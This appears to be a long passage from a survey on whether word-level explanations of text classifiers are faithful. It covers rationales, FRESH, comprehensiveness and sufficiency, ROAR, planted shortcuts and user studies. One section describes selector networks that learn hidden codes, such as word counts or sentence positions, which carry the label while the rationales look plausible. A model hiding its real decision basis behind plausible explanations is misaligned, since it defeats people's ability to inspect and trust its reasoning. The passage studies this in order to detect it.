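Recent experiments give little reason to trust attention maps on their own. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a language model told not to use a particular word. Where the model was otherwise most likely to use the word, the word received an average attention of 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it did not. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of message inserted into a model's input and measures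 the attention each received in 36 matched cases. The message that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour, and the only one that had an effect ranked third in attention.

Neither experiment involved text classification, and both averaged over heads, which could hide a single informative head. To find out whether a head matters, researchers have to disable it and see what changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* therefore treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses to test this way.

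### Evidence marked by people

A developer can restrict which words the classifier reads instead of interpreting attention weights. The chosen words are called a rationale. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) used the term for phrases highlighted by people. One annotator marked the phrases that supported the known label in 1,800 film reviews, about eight or nine phrases per review.

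They used the phrases to train an SVM. For each phrase, a program made a copy of the review without it, and the SVM had to be less confident about the copy. For a positive review, the requirement was

score(review) − score(review without the phrase) ≥ μ

where μ is a chosen margin. With 1,600 training reviews, the rationales raised accuracy on 200 new reviews from 88.5 to 92.2 per cent. Highlighting phrases in only half of the training reviews gave 91.7 per cent.

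People agreed fairly well about the evidence. In a separate test with four annotators, between 76 and 91 per cent of each person's phrases overlapped with a phrase that someone else had marked. But one annotator cited parts of four phrases as evidence for a negative label when another had cited those phrases for a positive one. One of the four was "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". Labelling and marking phrases took three annotators 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as labelling alone, and the fourth 4.5 times as long.

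These rationales record what a person considered important. The SVM still used every word of a new review and did not produce a rationale for its decision. It also needed the rest of the text, since an SVM trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained only on the text left after removing them.

### A selector and a predictor

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) presents a model that selects its own rationale. One network, the selector, reads the whole text and selects which words to keep. A second network, the predictor, predicts the label from those words alone. Training does not require anyone to mark words in the texts.

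Let zᵢ be 1 if the selector keeps word i and 0 if it does not. Training minimises the average of

(prediction − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of words kept) + λ₂ × Σ |zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁|

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards short rationales. The third counts the switches between kept and dropped words, so it favours phrases over scattered words. With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, values in the range that Lei and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.0042 for a ten-word phrase in the middle of a text and 0.0150 for ten separate words. The difference, 0.0108, is larger than their network's average squared error on whole reviews, which was 0.0087.

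The choice to keep or drop a word has no gradient, so the selector outputs probabilities. The program samples several rationales from them, calculates the loss for each, and adjusts the selector to make rationales with lower loss more likely.

They tested the model on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. In 994 reviews, people had labelled each sentence with the aspect it described. Precision in the table is the share of selected words that came from a sentence about the right aspect. All the methods selected 13 or 14 per cent of the words for appearance and 7 per cent for smell and palate.

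| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM with words and word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention weights | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Selector and predictor | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

These scores depended partly on the choice of training data. A beer with a high rating for smell usually has a high rating for appearance too, so a model can predict one from sentences about the other. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on subsets of about 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings were less closely related.

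### FRESH

Training the two networks together is unreliable because the selector learns only from the predictor's results, and the predictor sees only what the selector chooses. In 2020 the four researchers from the two sides of the attention dispute, Jain and Wallace and Wiegreffe and Pinter, jointly proposed a simpler method called FRESH. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, describe three steps:

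1. Train a classifier on the full texts and score every word by attention, gradients or any other method.
2. Keep a fixed share of each text, either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring passage.
3. Train a new classifier on the extracts alone, and use only this one for the final predictions.

The scores in the first step don't have to be faithful, because the final classifier can use only the words it receives. The table compares F1 scores for the best version of each method.

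| Task | Text kept | Full text | FRESH | Selector and predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Full film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Answers about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

FRESH scored 0.01 to 0.09 lower than a classifier that read the full text. The gap was largest for single sentences, where a fifth of the text is only three or four words. On those sentences, the selector and predictor's F1 score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 over five random starting points, while FRESH's stayed between 0.80 and 0.82.

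People who read only a passage that FRESH had extracted from a film review identified the review's verdict correctly 92 per cent of the time. But they were also right 84 per cent of the time with random passages of the same length, so guessing the label correctly from an extract is weak evidence that the extract was well chosen.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH shows with certainty which words the final classifier read, but not why those words were selected or how the classifier used them.

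### A label hidden in the selection

The unexplained selection can undermine the whole explanation. Suppose the company whose spam filter relied on the name of a mail server replaces that filter with a selector and a predictor. The selector reads the whole email, including the header. If Anna's email came through the suspicious server, the selector keeps "free", "claim" and "tickets", and the predictor labels the email spam. If the same email came through another server, the selector keeps "meeting", and the predictor labels it legitimate. Anna sees exactly the words that the predictor used, but they don't show her that the server's name determined the label.

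*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example. A hidden classifier decides whether a review is positive or negative. The selector then keeps the first word of the review if the decision is positive and the first two if it is negative, so the predictor can recover the decision by counting words. This model would be as accurate as the hidden classifier, but its rationales would reveal nothing about how that classifier made its decision. The same would be true if the selector instead kept three strongly positive or negative words, although the rationales would then look reasonable.

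Models can learn such codes without anyone designing them. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a beer review that compared the drink to swamp water. Lei and colleagues' method selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no" as the rationale and left out "pretty gross". In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025), the selector passed a signal about the class in most cases, usually through the position of the sentence it chose. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that the problem of poor rationales like these is more severe when the two networks are pretrained language models.

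Zheng and colleagues also tested whether people could understand a selector. They replaced single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms, such as "author" for "writer", and kept the cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The rationale still changed in 34 per cent of these cases for one model and 23 per cent for another. In the less stable but more accurate model, over 70 per cent of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences and got 45 of 80 right, close to chance. The selections were therefore hard to predict, but this does not show that they contained a code.

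### Proposed remedies

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network, trained to predict the label from the words the selector left out. The selector is trained to make this network fail. If the selector keeps only a comma, the third network succeeds because the real evidence is among the words left out. This enforces comprehensiveness, which requires a rationale to include all the useful evidence, alongside sufficiency, which requires it to be enough for the prediction. The paper reports that the change improved both accuracy and the rationales. But Zheng and colleagues point out that a selector could keep all the real evidence and still add a coded first word for the predictor to use.

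*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) trains some selectors to pick text that supports the correct label and others to pick text that supports a wrong one. The selectors for the correct label must find evidence that the others cannot imitate. A full stop cannot be such evidence, because nearly every text contains one.

A code can arise even if the training data contain no shortcut. Suppose that 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain a full stop, but early in training the selector happens to keep only the full stop in 30 of the positive reviews and 5 of the negative ones. Among the extracts, a lone full stop comes from a positive review 86 per cent of the time. The predictor learns this, and training then rewards the selector for continuing. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) addresses the problem by adding an attacker, a network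 that looks for words in each text that make the predictor choose the opposite label. If the attacker can do this with a full stop, training pushes the predictor to treat the full stop as neutral. Reviews with both praise and criticism complicate the method, because the attacker may find real evidence for the opposite label. The paper argues that the predictor can overcome this in practice.

*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* uses a simpler check. It divides each document into tenths and rejects any version of the model that selects from some tenth much more often for one class than the other. This catches codes based on position but would miss the one in Anna's filter, which depends on word choice.

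According to *This Reads Like That* (2023), Jacovi and Goldberg proposed reversing the order. The model first classifies the full text, then selects words until they are enough to produce the same label. Because the label comes from the full text, the method doesn't lose accuracy by hiding most of the words, as FRESH does. But it lacks FRESH's guarantee, because the classifier has processed the words outside the rationale and may have relied on them.

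## Tests of whether word scores are faithful

Anna could test her spam filter's explanation by deleting the three words it listed, and the spam probability would barely change. Researchers have built formal measures on the same idea. Most remove words and measure how the output changes, and much of the debate is about what a classifier's output on a damaged text can show.

### Removing the evidence, or keeping nothing else

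DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven collections of text in which people had marked the evidence for each label, and defined two measures of faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives its predicted label after reading the full text x, and let r be the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose the probability is 0.90 for the full text, 0.35 for the text without the rationale, and 0.80 for the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. A negative value means that removing part of the text raised the probability.

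The two measures can disagree when evidence is redundant. The earlier filter gives a message a spam probability of 0.95 if it contains "free" or "prize", and 0.05 otherwise. In a message with both words, the rationale "free" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0 because "prize" still triggers the filter when "free" is removed. The rationale containing both words has a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.90.

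An attribution method scores every token instead of choosing a rationale. DeYoung and colleagues therefore took the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens in turn and averaged the results. For comparison, they did the same with randomly ordered tokens, since some models lose confidence whichever words are removed. The table shows results for film reviews and for pairs of short sentences, where the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Agreement measures how well the scores match the words that people marked.

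| Source of scores | Reviews: agreement | Reviews: compreh. | Reviews: suff. | Pairs: compreh. | Pairs: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On the reviews, attention agreed best with people, but LIME did best on both measures of faithfulness, so agreement with people was a poor guide to faithfulness. On the sentence pairs, attention did worse on sufficiency than random scores did. LIME had an advantage, though, because these measures remove words, which is also how LIME estimates its scores.

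Published figures are comparable only if they use the same formulas. Kamp and colleagues swap the descriptions of the two measures, but their formulas match the originals. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, use absolute differences, so a rise in probability counts the same as a fall of the same size.

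### A question reduced to "did"

Both measures require running the classifier on texts that nobody would write. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed how strangely a network can behave on such texts in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the least important word and recalculates the importance of the rest, for as long as the prediction stays the same.

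One of their networks, which answered questions about a passage, chose the right answer to "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", and the confidence rose to 0.91. As a rationale, "did" would have a sufficiency of −0.13, which is better than the 0 scored by a rationale that leaves the confidence unchanged.

The same thing happened on sentence pairs, where the second sentence shrank to 1.5 words on average. Feng and colleagues showed people pairs that the network had labelled correctly, and to which it gave the same labels after the reduction. When the second sentence followed from the first, people chose the right label for 76 per cent of the full pairs but only 28 per cent of the reduced ones. People had no clear preference between the reduced sentences and sentences cut at random to the same length.

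When an importance score looks wrong, the fault may be in the network rather than the score. One passage gave different answers for two teams to the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word, and the network still gave the right answer without it, with a confidence of about 0.9. The low score correctly showed that the network did not rely on a word it should have needed. But the scores were also unstable. In another question, deleting one other word moved "advertisement" from most important to least important.

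Feng and colleagues then trained the networks further to make low-confidence predictions on reduced texts. This barely changed their accuracy on ordinary texts, and the average length of reduced questions about a passage rose from 2.3 words to 5.0.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, objected to measuring how the output changes when words are removed, because people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its data. They accepted that the missing words caused the change, since nothing else had changed. Suppose a developer trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with a mask. Every explanation depends on the output for a lone mask, which never appeared in the training data. That output depends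 largely on the network's starting weights and settings, so two equally accurate classifiers could give different explanations for reasons unrelated to the words.

How words are removed also matters. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens from texts in five ways and measured how far accuracy fell. Accuracy fell least when they hid tokens from the attention layers or replaced them with masks. Averaging the predictions over a language model's guesses at the missing words was often more than 10 percentage points worse than the best method, even though those guesses produce more natural text. A fluent guess can introduce misleading evidence that a mask would not.

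### Retraining after each removal

One reply to the objection is to retrain the classifier on examples with gaps. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The procedure removes the inputs that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. It repeats the training five times at each level of removal to allow for chance. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the method has found useful information. Because the new model was trained on examples with gaps, their unfamiliarity cannot account for the fall.

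Masking words and retraining the classifier can fail to show that a method is faithful when the text contains redundant evidence. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the original classifier relied on "great", a faithful method ranks "great" first and may give "liked" a low score. A new classifier trained with "great" masked can learn to use "liked" instead, so accuracy hardly changes.

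Their version, Recursive ROAR, recalculates the scores with the new classifier before masking each further tenth of the tokens. If that classifier relies on "liked", a faithful method will now rank it highly, and the program will mask it next. Madsen and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried the same information while the rest were useless. Recursive ROAR gave the same result as removing the four informative features first, while ordinary ROAR did worse.

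They summarised each result as a percentage:

faithfulness = (area between the random-masking curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random-masking curve and the fully masked level)

Suppose that, at a single level of masking, performance is 0.80 after masking random words, 0.65 after masking the method's top words, and 0.50 with everything masked. The method's score is then (0.80 − 0.65) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 50 per cent. A score of 0 means the method is no better than random, and a negative score means it is worse. The table gives results for a recurrent network with attention and for RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT.

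| Task | Recurrent: attention | Recurrent: gradient | Recurrent: Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Film-review sentences | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| Sentence pairs | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes records | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |

Integrated Gradients was the best method on the sentence pairs for RoBERTa but worse than random for the recurrent network. It takes about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, and Madsen and colleagues concluded that the extra computation is rarely worthwhile. Accuracy usually fell most when the first 10 or 20 per cent of tokens were removed, so the methods were better at finding the strongest evidence than at ranking the rest.

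Attention did well on most of the eight tasks. This only seems to contradict the experiments by Jain and Wallace and by Serrano and Smith, which tested whether one trained network's output depended on its attention weights. ROAR tests whether the highlighted words contain information that a newly trained network needs, which is closer to Wiegreffe and Pinter's test, which imposed attention weights on a second classifier.

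Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their test evaluates a method on a type of network and a task, not on one trained model. This limitation would matter to the company whose spam filter relied on the name of a mail server. If the company masked the server's name in every message and retrained the filter, the new filter could learn to use "free" and "claim" and might be just as accurate. This would not show that the old filter had ignored the server's name.

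Masking can also leak the label. If a method correctly highlights "bad" in negative reviews, the program masks the word there but leaves it in some positive ones. A new classifier can then treat "bad" as a sign of a positive review. This can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in ROAR scores linked to how blurred an attribution map is.

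### Training a classifier to accept gaps

The other response is to include texts with missing words in the original training, so that the classifier does not need to be retrained to test an explanation. Hase and colleagues paired every training text with a copy that had the same label but kept only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by as much as 22.9 points, and the differences between ways of removing words almost disappeared.

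The explanation scores changed too. The table gives results for sentence pairs, in percentage points. Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. Local search starts from random sets and keeps small changes that improve the score. Each method could run the classifier about 1,000 times.

| Method | Suff., ordinary training | Suff., training with gaps | Compreh., ordinary training | Compreh., training with gaps |
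|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| Local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |

With ordinary training, random search found small sets of words that made the classifier slightly more confident than the full text did. After training with gaps, the best sets it found lowered the probability by 15 points. Some of the earlier success therefore came from the classifier's erratic outputs on fragments, as with "did". Random search also had better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons, but this is not independent evidence that its explanations are faithful, because the search optimises sufficiency.

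*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) combines training on masked texts with the recursive test. The program masks the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens, recalculates the scores and repeats, using the same classifier throughout. At each step it checks statistically whether the masked text still resembles the classifier's training data. Unlike ROAR, this method tests one particular model and can be applied to a single text. But the model has to be trained for the purpose, and testing a specially trained copy of an existing spam filter would not show whether explanations of the original are faithful.

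### Planted shortcuts

A more direct test uses a classifier whose evidence the researchers already know. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial shortcuts in three collections of text and checked whether attribution methods could find them. They used invented tokens, here called A, B and C, in three kinds of rule:

- **Single token:** A means that the label is negative, and B means that it is positive.
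- **Token in context:** A and B have these meanings only if C is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** A followed by B means negative, and B followed by A means positive.

Real classifiers learn similar rules. Bastings and colleagues cite sentiment classifiers that largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", which depends on both numbers.

They copied some of the original texts, inserted the tokens at random positions, and labelled each copy according to the rule. These copies made the training data 20 per cent larger. For the two-token rules, they also inserted single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that A or B alone would appear in training but not help predict the label.

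Two checks confirmed that the classifiers used the rule. They correctly labelled at least 99.7 per cent of test texts containing a shortcut, compared with 50 per cent for classifiers trained only on the original data. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average for any collection.

Precision is the share of shortcut tokens that a method ranks first, or in the first two places if the shortcut is a pair of tokens. The table gives the results for full film reviews. The recurrent network is an LSTM. "Gradient length" is the square root of the sum of a token's squared gradients.

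| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
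| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

All five methods found the single token in the LSTM almost every time, but their results differed widely on the two-token rules. Gradient length was the best method for BERT and one of the worst for the LSTM. A developer who tested methods only on single words could therefore choose one that fails on phrases.

Some small changes to the methods had large effects on precision. Averaging BERT's gradients instead of taking their length let positive and negative numbers cancel out, and precision fell to between 0.38 and 0.45 across the three collections. Changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients from zeros to masks raised its precision on the single token in the table from 0.59 to 0.99. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

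The results come from one trained model and one run per setting. Madsen and colleagues consider planted shortcuts more valid than the other tests they surveyed, but point out that a classifier may behave differently on texts without a shortcut. A rule that decides the label by itself is also simpler than the evidence in most reviews, where many weak clues add up.

This may help explain why the tests rank methods differently. On full film reviews, Integrated Gradients scored higher than the gradient for RoBERTa in Recursive ROAR, but lower than gradient length for BERT in the shortcut test. The models, calculations and tasks differed slightly. The shortcut test counts only the top one or two tokens, while ROAR uses the whole ranking.

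### Classifiers with nothing to find

If a classifier's training data contain no pattern, an attribution method's preference for certain words or positions cannot reflect a rule that helps the classifier predict the label. Kamp and colleagues used this idea in 2025 to compare six attribution methods on BERT and ModernBERT, a more recent model of the same kind. They used three artificial datasets, each with 8,000 training texts of 20 tokens and random labels. One contained random strings of full stops and commas, another combined "table", "the" and full stops, and the third used random orderings of punctuation marks. They trained each model ten times.

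They recorded which token each method ranked first, then measured how far the results were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. On the strings of full stops and commas, the distance for positions was as follows.

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
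| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The newer model, ModernBERT, was not consistently better. Averaged over the methods, its preference for certain positions was weaker or equal on all three datasets, but its preference for certain tokens was stronger.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal any of this. On the punctuation dataset, both were close to 0 for every method, because the classifiers' predictions barely changed no matter what Kamp and colleagues removed. A sufficiency of 0 would normally suggest an excellent explanation. The two measures are therefore of little use when the classifier has not learned its task.

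Some of the bias in this experiment may come from the networks rather than the attribution methods. A network could be more sensitive to its first token even if that token does not help it predict the label, and a faithful method would then rank the first token highly. But different methods gave different results for the same networks, so the networks alone cannot explain the pattern.

Kamp and colleagues also tested classifiers that had learned a real task, recognising statements about causes. Each text combined three sentences that either all described causes or all did not. The sentences appeared in all six possible orders, so the strongest clue should have come first, second and third equally often. Both models had F1 scores above 0.98, but the explanations for BERT still slightly favoured the last sentence. LIME's results varied least between training runs.

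A related check replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. An explanation that describes what the network learned should then change. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried this on image classifiers and found that some explanation methods produced almost the same picture before and after. A program that highlighted the rarest words in Anna's email would fail this check, because it would highlight the same words for any filter.

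Passing the check is weaker evidence, since an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong. A partial resemblance also doesn't always mean that a method is useless. For example, part of each gradient-times-input score comes from the token's embedding, which the check may leave unchanged.

### Do methods have to agree?

Bastings and colleagues show four explanations of one BERT prediction about a film review. The token "eastwood" had the highest score by gradient length, the lowest by gradient times input and by LIME, and a score in between by Integrated Gradients. A developer who wanted to know whether the classifier associated certain actors with good reviews could find support for either answer.

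Some disagreement between methods is legitimate because they measure different things. "Good" in "not good" had a positive Shapley value and a negative leave-one-out score, and both were correct. Other disagreements may be smaller than they look. Kamp and colleagues report that the methods in an earlier study of sentence pairs favored different types of words but often picked out words from the same phrase.

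Madsen and colleagues argue that agreement between methods cannot establish faithfulness, because the method used for comparison may itself be unfaithful. Two methods with the same bias towards the start of a text would agree because of that bias. Disagreement can still be a useful warning. In the experiments with random labels, the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position bias in all six combinations of dataset and model, and the strongest token bias in four.

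### What a contribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies even to perfectly calculated contributions. The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness means that the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. The linearity condition means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the contribution it would have in its own function.

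A filter with a single feature shows the idea. The feature is the share of a message's words written in capitals, the baseline is 0, and the message has a share of 0.4. Two invented filters give these scores:

| Share of capitals | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 (the message) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

Each filter has only one feature, so completeness fixes that feature's contribution at 1.0 − 0 = +1.0 in both. But adding more capitals raises the first filter's score and lowers the second's, so you can't tell from the contribution alone which filter you have.

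Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen for any contribution and any behaviour near the input. Suppose a user tries to decide between two possible behaviours from the contribution alone. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of recognising each behaviour correctly in the worst case. For every decision rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing.

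The theorem applies when the feature varies continuously around its current value, the baseline includes values outside that range, and the type of model is flexible enough to represent functions made of straight pieces, as most neural networks are. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to features with more than a few separate values. The theorem therefore does not directly cover a word that is either present or absent, though it applies to small changes in the numbers of an embedding. The same kind of mistake can happen with whole words, as the "not good" example shows.

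A worst-case result also does not show how often the methods fail in practice. For one simple family of curves, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the contribution is wrong between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. In their experiments with neural networks, none of which used text, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing when used to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method did well on images.

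Contributions are still reliable for linear models, and the gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model on altered inputs. If Anna wants to know whether removing "free" would get her email through the filter, the most reliable method is to remove the word and run the filter again.

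### A legal test in 2026

El Kacemi and colleagues used these measures to test whether adding a training term meant to reduce stereotypes changed the faithfulness of a classifier's explanations. The classifier was LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, trained on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to predict which of ten articles an applicant said a state had violated. For each explanation method, they kept the highest-scoring 1, 5 or 10 per cent of tokens and masked the rest. The table gives average sufficiency over five training runs, where lower is better.

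| Tokens kept | SHAP: ordinary training | SHAP: added term | Integrated Gradients: ordinary training | Integrated Gradients: added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.168 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 | 0.126 | 0.195 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 | 0.124 | 0.257 |

SHAP's sufficiency got worse in all five runs at every level, while comprehensiveness hardly changed. The added term did not make the predictions consistently fairer, so an auditor could not have inferred a change in fairness from the change in explanations. Training with randomly re-paired words instead of the intended opposites had much the same effect on sufficiency, so the stereotypes themselves were not responsible.

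It is less certain that the explanations became less faithful. The classifier read at most 512 tokens, so the test kept about 5 tokens at the lowest level and 51 at the highest. Keeping more of the supposed evidence made almost no difference to SHAP's sufficiency with ordinary training, and made it worse with the added term. Both patterns could arise if the measure mainly reflects how each model reacts to text that is almost all masks. El Kacemi and colleagues acknowledge that masked texts are unlike the training data and may account for part of the result. The agreement between SHAP and Integrated Gradients does not rule this out, because the same masking test produced both sets of figures.

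The SHAP scores are also likely to be noisy. The program used 128 altered copies per case, fewer than the number of tokens in a full-length input. Yang and colleagues had found large differences between runs even with 200 copies. Repeating the explanations with different random seeds would measure this noise, and scoring randomly chosen tokens would show how much of the change in sufficiency came from the masks.

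### Choosing a test

The right test depends on whether the question is about a text, a trained classifier or an attribution method.

| Question | Suitable test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Would removing this word change the label? | Remove it and run the classifier again | Applies only to that change in that text |
| How much does this classifier's output depend on the highlighted words? | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, compared with random words | The classifier may react to the gaps themselves |
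| Do the highlighted words contain information that this type of classifier needs? | Recursive ROAR | Does not test one trained classifier |
| Can removal tests be made fairer for one classifier? | Train it on texts with masked words, then test it | Does not apply to a classifier already in use without such training |
| Can the method find a particular kind of shortcut? | Plant one and check the ranking | Other evidence may be harder to find |
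| Does the method favour certain words or positions? | Explain classifiers trained on random labels | The network may have preferences of its own |
| Does the explanation depend on what the network learned? | Replace the weights with random numbers | An unfaithful method can pass |

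## Whether word explanations help people

A faithful list of the words that mattered to a spam filter may still not help the filter's user, who might misread the list, or understand it and act as they would have without it. Researchers have therefore tested whether explanations help people make better decisions, notice a model's mistakes, predict its behaviour or repair it. Most experiments on word explanations date from 2018 to 2021 and used classifiers far weaker than current language models.

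### Reading the colours

Word explanations usually colour a text's words, with a stronger colour for a higher score. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read the colours correctly. They showed 50 online workers 150 review sentences each, gave every word a random colour strength, and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. Because the colours were random, any effect of a word's length or meaning on the 7,500 ratings came from the readers.

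Short words got lower ratings than their colours warranted, perhaps because a long word fills a larger coloured area. Strong sentiment and short sentences raised the ratings. Capital letters, the word's position and the number of sentences a worker had already seen also affected them. Word length had the same effect in a German fact-checking task and with real Integrated Gradients scores, and *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced it with SHAP values on Wikipedia text. If "bad" and "disappointing" contribute equally to a score, a reader of the coloured text will probably think "disappointing" mattered more.

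Bar charts, which EluciDebug had used, removed the effect of word length. Schuff and colleagues also tried adjusting each colour to cancel the error their statistical model predicted, and this reduced the drift in ratings over a session.

### Making better decisions

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by paid writers. A linear SVM classified 87 per cent of the test reviews correctly. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. A heatmap coloured the ten words with the heaviest weights but did not show which label each word supported.

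| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 51.1% |
| The SVM's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The label and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the SVM was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Showing people a heatmap without the SVM's predicted label improved their accuracy only slightly. Adding a heatmap to the label improved it by 10.6 percentage points, but this does not show that people learned anything from the words. The SVM was so much more accurate than they were that any display that made them agree with it more often would have raised their accuracy. When Lai and Tan coloured random words instead, people followed the label for 73.4 per cent of reviews, compared with 78.7 per cent for the real heatmap. Both figures were higher than for the label alone, so much of the heatmap's effect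 on agreement did not depend on which words it coloured. People also followed the SVM more often when they were falsely told it was only 50 per cent accurate than when they were told nothing about its accuracy.

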